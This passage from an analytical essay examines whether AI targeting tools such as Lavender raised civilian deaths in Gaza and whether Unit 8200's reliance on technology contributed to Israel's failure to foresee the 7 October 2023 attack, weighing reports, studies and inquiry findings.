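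Software could also raise the number of deaths per strike. Abraham reported that a system called "Where's Daddy?" tracked marked men and signalled when they entered their family homes. Balmer (2026) reports in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* that officers in *NAZA* said the phrase "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, was enough to trigger a strike. Someone still had to decide that it was acceptable to attack a home full of relatives.

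Software and human decisions both played a part in the killing of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. Ynet reported that Israeli intelligence had intercepted his calls but could not locate him until an AI tool estimated his position from background sounds such as sonic booms. The tool correctly placed him in a densely populated area, which commanders chose to bomb after receiving warnings about it. The strike on 31 October 2023 killed him, and human rights organisations later reported more than 125 civilian deaths.

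The film's directors put little of the blame on machine error. They interviewed 24 soldiers and concluded in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that the killing of civilians was intentional, a charge Israel rejects. They had already published some of the testimony in +972 and The Guardian, so the film is not wholly independent confirmation of those reports. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that AI added to the toll by supplying more people and buildings to attack. The evidence is much weaker for Ben Daniel's larger claim that destruction on this scale was impossible without AI.

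### Whether people trusted the software too much

AI could also have caused deaths by making its users less careful. This could happen through automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. One soldier quoted in the London Review of Books said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism", which suggests this bias but reflects only one person's attitude.

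Kahn and colleagues tested this tendency in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same experiment in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer.

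In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These rates include rounds where the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice alone, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often. In about 45% of rounds, they stuck with a wrong answer even though the AI was right.

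So trained people do not always approve what a machine recommends. But the cadets could check the advice by looking at the aircraft, whereas an analyst cannot tell from a picture whether a man belongs to Hamas. The cadets were also answering a ten-round survey, without exhausting shifts or a commander demanding more targets. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which the study cites, found that people make more of these errors with a tool that is consistently very accurate. If Lavender was right nine times in ten, it may have been especially easy to trust.

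The study also distinguishes cases where standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault then lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures. This distinction fits Gaza better than the study's main result does. Sources for both the Post and Abraham said the army itself reduced the number of checks, and a careful analyst following such rules would still have forwarded bad targets.

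### The records that would settle it

The IDF could answer most of these questions with a log of its strikes. For each strike, the log would need to record whether the target first came from software or a person, what corroboration the analyst found and how long the check took, how many civilian deaths the planners expected, and how many people died. It would also need to include Lavender's score and the threshold in force that day, which would show how doubtful each identification was. Researchers could then compare targets from software with targets from people under the same casualty limit. They could also compare strikes before and after the IDF halved the limit for junior militants in November 2023, which would help separate the effects of the limit and the software.

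Some of these records may not exist. The New York Times found that the IDF routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes. Anadolu Agency, summarising Ben Daniel's essay, reported that the IDF had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026 and that it recorded everyone it killed on an algorithm's recommendation as a terrorist. If it did label them all that way, Lavender's mistakes would not appear in its files. That labelling is hard to reconcile with a database of only 8,900 dead militants, unless the two are separate records.

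*Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the military announced its first criminal investigations into troop conduct in the war. The investigations focus on the killings of a five-year-old girl and her family and of 15 paramedics, so they are unlikely to produce the strike log. Outside evidence could fill part of the gap. The Health Ministry publishes the names and ages of the dead, and Airwars, a London-based monitor, has documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Investigators who had the IDF's target lists could match them against those names and count how often the intended target was among the dead.

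## Whether reliance on technology contributed to the surprise of 7 October

Besides supplying targets, Unit 8200 has to warn Israel of attacks. It gave no warning before 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Two former senior commanders told the Post that the focus on AI was a significant reason for the surprise. They argued that the unit gave too much weight to what its technology found and made it hard for analysts to get a warning to the top.

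There is good evidence that the unit changed much as they describe. It is harder to show that these changes are why Israel was surprised, because the unit had obtained the Hamas plan and one of its analysts had understood it.

### How Unit 8200 changed

By October 2023, 60% of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier, according to one of the Post's sources. The share of other staff, including linguists and analysts, therefore fell from about 70% to 40%. The Post gives no headcount, and the share could have fallen this far without any cuts if the unit grew by three-quarters over the decade. But three people said that Sariel and other intelligence leaders cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders they considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. The cuts fit Sariel's prediction that software would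 replace most foreign-language analysts.

The Israeli journalist Yoav Limor had described similar closures a year before the Post did. In Israel Hayom's *Israel had slam dunk intelligence on the Oct. 7 attack* (2024), first published in December 2023, he wrote that the unit had closed two sections during its commander's tenure, one covering hand-held radios and the other open sources. Limor thought both could have helped provide early signs of an attack. He didn't report why they closed, and his article is an angry commentary that calls for the commander and many other officers to go.

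Two former senior military leaders told the Post that the emphasis on technology had eroded the culture of warning, in which a junior analyst who thought the bosses were wrong could go over their heads to senior commanders. According to the text in the NZ Herald, former commanders had also met to share their worries about a "religious attitude toward AI" in Unit 8200. Ben Caspit, who has interviewed every living commander of the unit for his book, blamed hubris and said that "you can't replace the guy who screams". Such a change in culture is hard to measure. These people know the unit well, but those who led it in earlier years may remember its customs as healthier than they were.

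### W.'s warning

The Post gives the example of an experienced female analyst who had brought Hamas's plans for breaching the border to light but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. The Post does not name her, but she is almost certainly W., whom some reports call V. (both letters stand for the Hebrew letter vav). W. fits the description because she was a veteran of Unit 8200 who studied Hamas's invasion plan and spent months trying to make senior officers take it seriously.

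In 2018, Israeli intelligence uncovered the Hamas plan that it called Jericho Wall, and in May 2022 it obtained a more detailed version, according to Ynetnews' *Jericho Wall*. Most of the senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described forces that Hamas hoped to build one day. Only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers, W. among them, insisted that Hamas could carry it out.

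In late May 2023, two companies of Hamas's elite Nukhba force practised taking over a mock kibbutz and waving flags on top of its synagogue. On 6 July, W. sent an email about the exercise headed "Death in the Kibbutz at all Costs", according to The Jerusalem Post, which cited a report by the Israeli broadcaster N12. A few days later she added a line from a conversation during the training, "Waiting for instructions from you so that we can enter their gate." A colleague called her report "golden intelligence".

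A senior intelligence officer praised the work but called the scenario "completely imaginary", and wanted to separate what Hamas did for show from what was realistic. W. firmly rejected this, because Hamas had the capability to do what it was practising. She also cautioned that the plan might have no timetable, which would make it hard for intelligence to warn of an attack.

The officer appears to have been Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror, the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guards the border. Israel's High Court allowed his name to be published in October 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. W. contacted the division again in late September 2023. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, quotes an email to the division's intelligence officer and others in which she said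 Jericho Wall was "no longer a plan only on paper". Amidror told her that a raid was unlikely and postponed the discussion until after the Sukkot holiday, but Hamas attacked before it could take place.

W. reached the Gaza Division, while the Post reported that she could not get a meeting at the top of her own unit. These can both be true because the division and her unit belong to separate chains of command. Ynetnews reported in November 2023 that her emails had stopped at the division and at Southern Command, the regional headquarters above it. Her direct superior, a lieutenant colonel, had not raised the matter with the commander of Unit 8200, who said her document had never reached him. N12, however, reported that she had managed to share her warnings with him. Even that would not contradict the Post, since he could have received the warnings without meeting her.

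There was one more chance to raise the warning on 3 October, when Aharon Haliva, then head of Military Intelligence, visited the base where W. served. She wasn't at the meeting, but according to Limor, her superior cut short his holiday to attend and tried to warn Haliva, who dismissed the warning. Haliva's office denied this. Ynetnews published a summary of the visit that did not mention her scenario and concluded that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, did not want matters to deteriorate.

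In Haliva's defence, Ynetnews argued that a documented warning would have had to pass through other officers to reach him. But the culture of warning was meant to let an analyst bypass those officers. If Ynetnews was right about how the system worked in 2023, that culture had already weakened, or had never been as strong as the former commanders remember.

The surprise of 7 October does not show that AI weakened Unit 8200. Lookouts on the Gaza border, who did not work for the unit, also reported signs of a large attack. N12 reported that a senior commander threatened to court-martial them if they brought up "this nonsense" again. The unit's reorganisation can't explain why officers elsewhere in the army ignored their own soldiers.

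W. and Amidror had the same reports of the same exercises. They disagreed about whether Hamas intended to do what it was rehearsing, not about anything that software had found. A perfect translation would not have settled that. More Arabic specialists might have helped, but only if some of them had agreed with W. and senior officers had listened.

### What the inquiries found

The IDF published the main findings of its own inquiry in February 2025. Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), based on a summary the military gave to NPR, reported that the misunderstanding of Hamas went back decades. It therefore began before Sariel took command and before the unit first experimented with data science in about 2013.

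The night before the attack, Military Intelligence and Southern Command received at least five warning signs, including the activation of dozens of SIM cards in Gaza. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers explained each one away, mainly because similar things had happened before. The investigators found no negligence that night but blamed "a rigid mindset".

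They were harsher about Unit 8200's earlier choices. For years the unit had mostly tracked senior Hamas leaders, and its deliberate policy was not to actively watch lower-ranking commanders and fighters. It therefore missed the plan spreading from dozens of operatives on Friday to hundreds by the evening and thousands overnight. Even while militants were using phones and radios inside Israel, Military Intelligence had no location data for them. If Limor is right that the unit had closed its radio section, that probably made matters worse.

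This policy seems inconsistent with Lavender's long list of junior militants. The unit may have collected data on these people so that the IDF could find them in a war, without following their daily activities. As far as the Post reports, none of the targeting programs estimated whether Hamas was about to invade.

Other evidence suggests that the IDF was more interested in targets than in warning. Senior officers told a later inquiry that the General Staff saw Gaza's roughly 15,000 rockets as the main threat, so most intelligence resources went to them. Hanan Shai, a retired colonel, complained in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* (Lappin, 2025) that the army had organised everything around databases of targets. This is a more convincing criticism of the AI programme than the claim that its software misled anyone about the invasion. Even if the software worked as intended, it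 could have drawn people and money away from warning.

The IDF later asked a committee under Maj. Gen. (res.) Sami Turgeman to review its inquiries. The committee examined 25 of them, interviewed 80 officials and released its main findings in November 2025. Israel National News listed the six causes it identified:

- a false picture of the threat from Hamas
- poor understanding by intelligence, and a failure to give enough warning
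- a failure to deal with the Jericho Wall plan
- a flawed organisational and operational culture
- a lasting gap between the threats the IDF defined and its preparations for them
- bad decisions and deployment of forces on the night itself

The list does not mention technology, though excessive trust in it could count as part of a flawed culture. The committee also concluded that the IDF had not lacked information, and that proper analysis of it "could and should have led to an alert", according to the official summary. It criticised Military Intelligence, the directorate that includes Unit 8200, for failing to track Hamas's growing capabilities and detect its final preparations.

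### Sariel's answer

Sariel announced his resignation in September 2024 and accepted responsibility for the failure. In February 2025, shortly before he handed over command, he told about 600 commanders, "I failed," and asked for forgiveness. According to Yehoshua's *October 7 was not an accident*, Sariel also invited them to read a 148-page report on Unit 8200's mistakes.

Sariel spent most of the speech on the rest of the army. He called the failure "a disease that spread through the military" and complained that the inquiry had not examined how it spread. He argued that Sinwar would have dropped the plan if the IDF had moved tanks to the border and put drones in the air that night. This may be true, but it shifts attention from the unit that should have given the warning to the commanders who could have acted without a clear warning.

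Yehoshua's account of the speech doesn't mention AI. The closest Sariel came was saying that the army had wrongly believed "the land barrier and intelligence units alone would secure us". Sariel, who ran the largest intelligence unit, was admitting that the army had trusted too much in intelligence as a whole, which includes far more than software.

### AI and older technology

Many critics blame "technology" for the surprise without distinguishing AI from the border wall. *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding 2024), by a former CIA analyst, describes how the military relied on the wall, its cameras and its sensors for both protection and warning. Hamas broke through with explosives and bulldozers and disabled the surveillance with cheap drones. The equipment failed because Hamas could destroy it, and a better algorithm would not have helped once the cameras were gone.

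Confidence in the fence also predated Sariel's command. Saar Koursh, who had run the company that built it, often called Gaza his "showroom", according to New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure*, which cites a 2016 interview. Yossi Yehoshua made the broader charge that Israel's leaders had become addicted to intelligence from advanced technology. "We shouted 'cyber' and fell asleep at the wheel," he wrote, in a passage that DW quoted. The Center for Israel Education lists "overreliance on technological surveillance" among the findings of the February 2025 inquiry. Such surveillance includes interception, which Unit 8200 did long before it used machine learning.

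Some of the unit's important computer systems broke down on 6 October and were repaired only about 90 minutes before the attack, according to an Israeli Channel 12 report cited in JNS's *Critical IDF intel systems were down on morning of Oct. 7*. Such an outage could hurt any modern intelligence service, whether or not it used AI.

The best evidence that AI specifically contributed to the surprise comes from Maj. Gen. (res.) Roni Numa, who heads the IDF's inquiry into its handling of Jericho Wall. In remarks published in July 2026, he said he was shocked to find that "very serious people" in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes him as saying that they wanted a machine to do the work of someone who understood the language and culture and could interpret what he heard.

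Speech-to-text software turns an intercepted call into text that an analyst or another program can search. Even a good transcript can lose the tone of voice from which an experienced listener can tell whether a fighter is boasting or giving an order. W. and Amidror disagreed about something close to this, and it gives Numa's complaint a basis beyond nostalgia. He also had access to the people and documents involved, which makes him a better source than most.

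But Numa didn't say how many listeners the software had replaced, or identify a call it had misunderstood. His main conclusion was broader: "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas." He said the IDF had failed to understand the group's plans for nearly a decade.

### Conformity and wrong assumptions

Michael Milshtein, a former military intelligence officer who studies Palestinian affairs, also considers misunderstanding of the enemy the main cause. In the Hebrew version of his article, Ynet's *בין שני מחדלים* (2026), he argues that knowledge of Arabic and Arab culture declined in Israeli intelligence over the 50 years after the 1973 Yom Kippur War, which also began with a surprise attack. In his account, abstract theory and a focus on operations replaced that knowledge, and growing reliance on AI to process information and reach conclusions has made the problem worse in recent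 years.

Uri Bar-Joseph, a leading scholar of the 1973 failure, points to conformity. He told Milshtein that many people in Military Intelligence had warned of war in 1973 and been ignored by their chief, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. He called this "intolerable conformity" (quoted in Milshtein 2026, *50 years and one day*).

Organisations well outside Unit 8200 shared its view. The Shin Bet, whose main advantage in Gaza was supposed to be human sources, also thought the activity on the night before the attack was probably a drill or a limited operation. According to Ynetnews, a Mossad team whose job was to challenge assessments had accepted the view that Hamas was deterred. The IDF set up "red teams" to question its assumptions about Hamas, but in late September the teams largely endorsed those assumptions. If AI had been the main cause, the organisations that depended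 less on it would probably have done better.

AI could still have contributed to the conformity. Cutting Arabic specialists and removing sceptical leaders leaves fewer people likely to disagree. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), an article on the politics behind the surprise, treats the psychological and organisational causes as reinforcing one another, and suggests that less confidence in technology, or more openness to the border lookouts, might have made the surprise less likely. Jones and Pinfold, in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, also criticise over-reliance on technical intelligence, but place more weight on the agencies' deference to wrong assumptions and short-sighted priorities set by the prime minister's office.

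### What the unit changed

According to Ynetnews, three sources told the Post that Unit 8200 has sought Arabic speakers since the attack, including some to evaluate and critique its AI systems. This is a sensible response to Numa's complaint, as long as commanders listen when these people find a problem.

The Jerusalem Post, summarising an investigation by the Guardian, +972 and Local Call, reported that the unit had also been training a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. To cover spoken dialects, the developers gathered about 100 billion words for a chatbot that could answer questions about the people the unit monitors. They were still training it in the second half of 2024, and the investigation did not establish whether the unit had deployed it.

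The IDF declined to discuss particular methods because of their sensitivity, but said it follows "a meticulous process in every use of technological abilities", with professional staff closely involved. The model might interpret slang more accurately than the older tools did. But if a commander already believes that Hamas is deterred, it could also produce a fluent summary of the evidence for that belief.

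In October 2026 Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, gave W. a certificate of appreciation at an event on the lessons of 7 October. Ben Kimon reported that Zamir praised her intellectual courage and told commanders not to allow critical thinking to be suppressed. The award recognises that W. was right, but it doesn't give other analysts a procedure for getting a meeting.

The 148-page report on Unit 8200 and the full findings of Numa's inquiry could show much more about AI's role. They would need to establish why the unit closed its radio section and cut Arabic specialists, whether its leaders expected software to do that work, and how often junior analysts took concerns directly to senior commanders before and after Sariel took over in 2021. If the unit's unheard recordings of calls from the days before the attack survive, Arabic specialists could listen to them and compare them with what the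 software reported.
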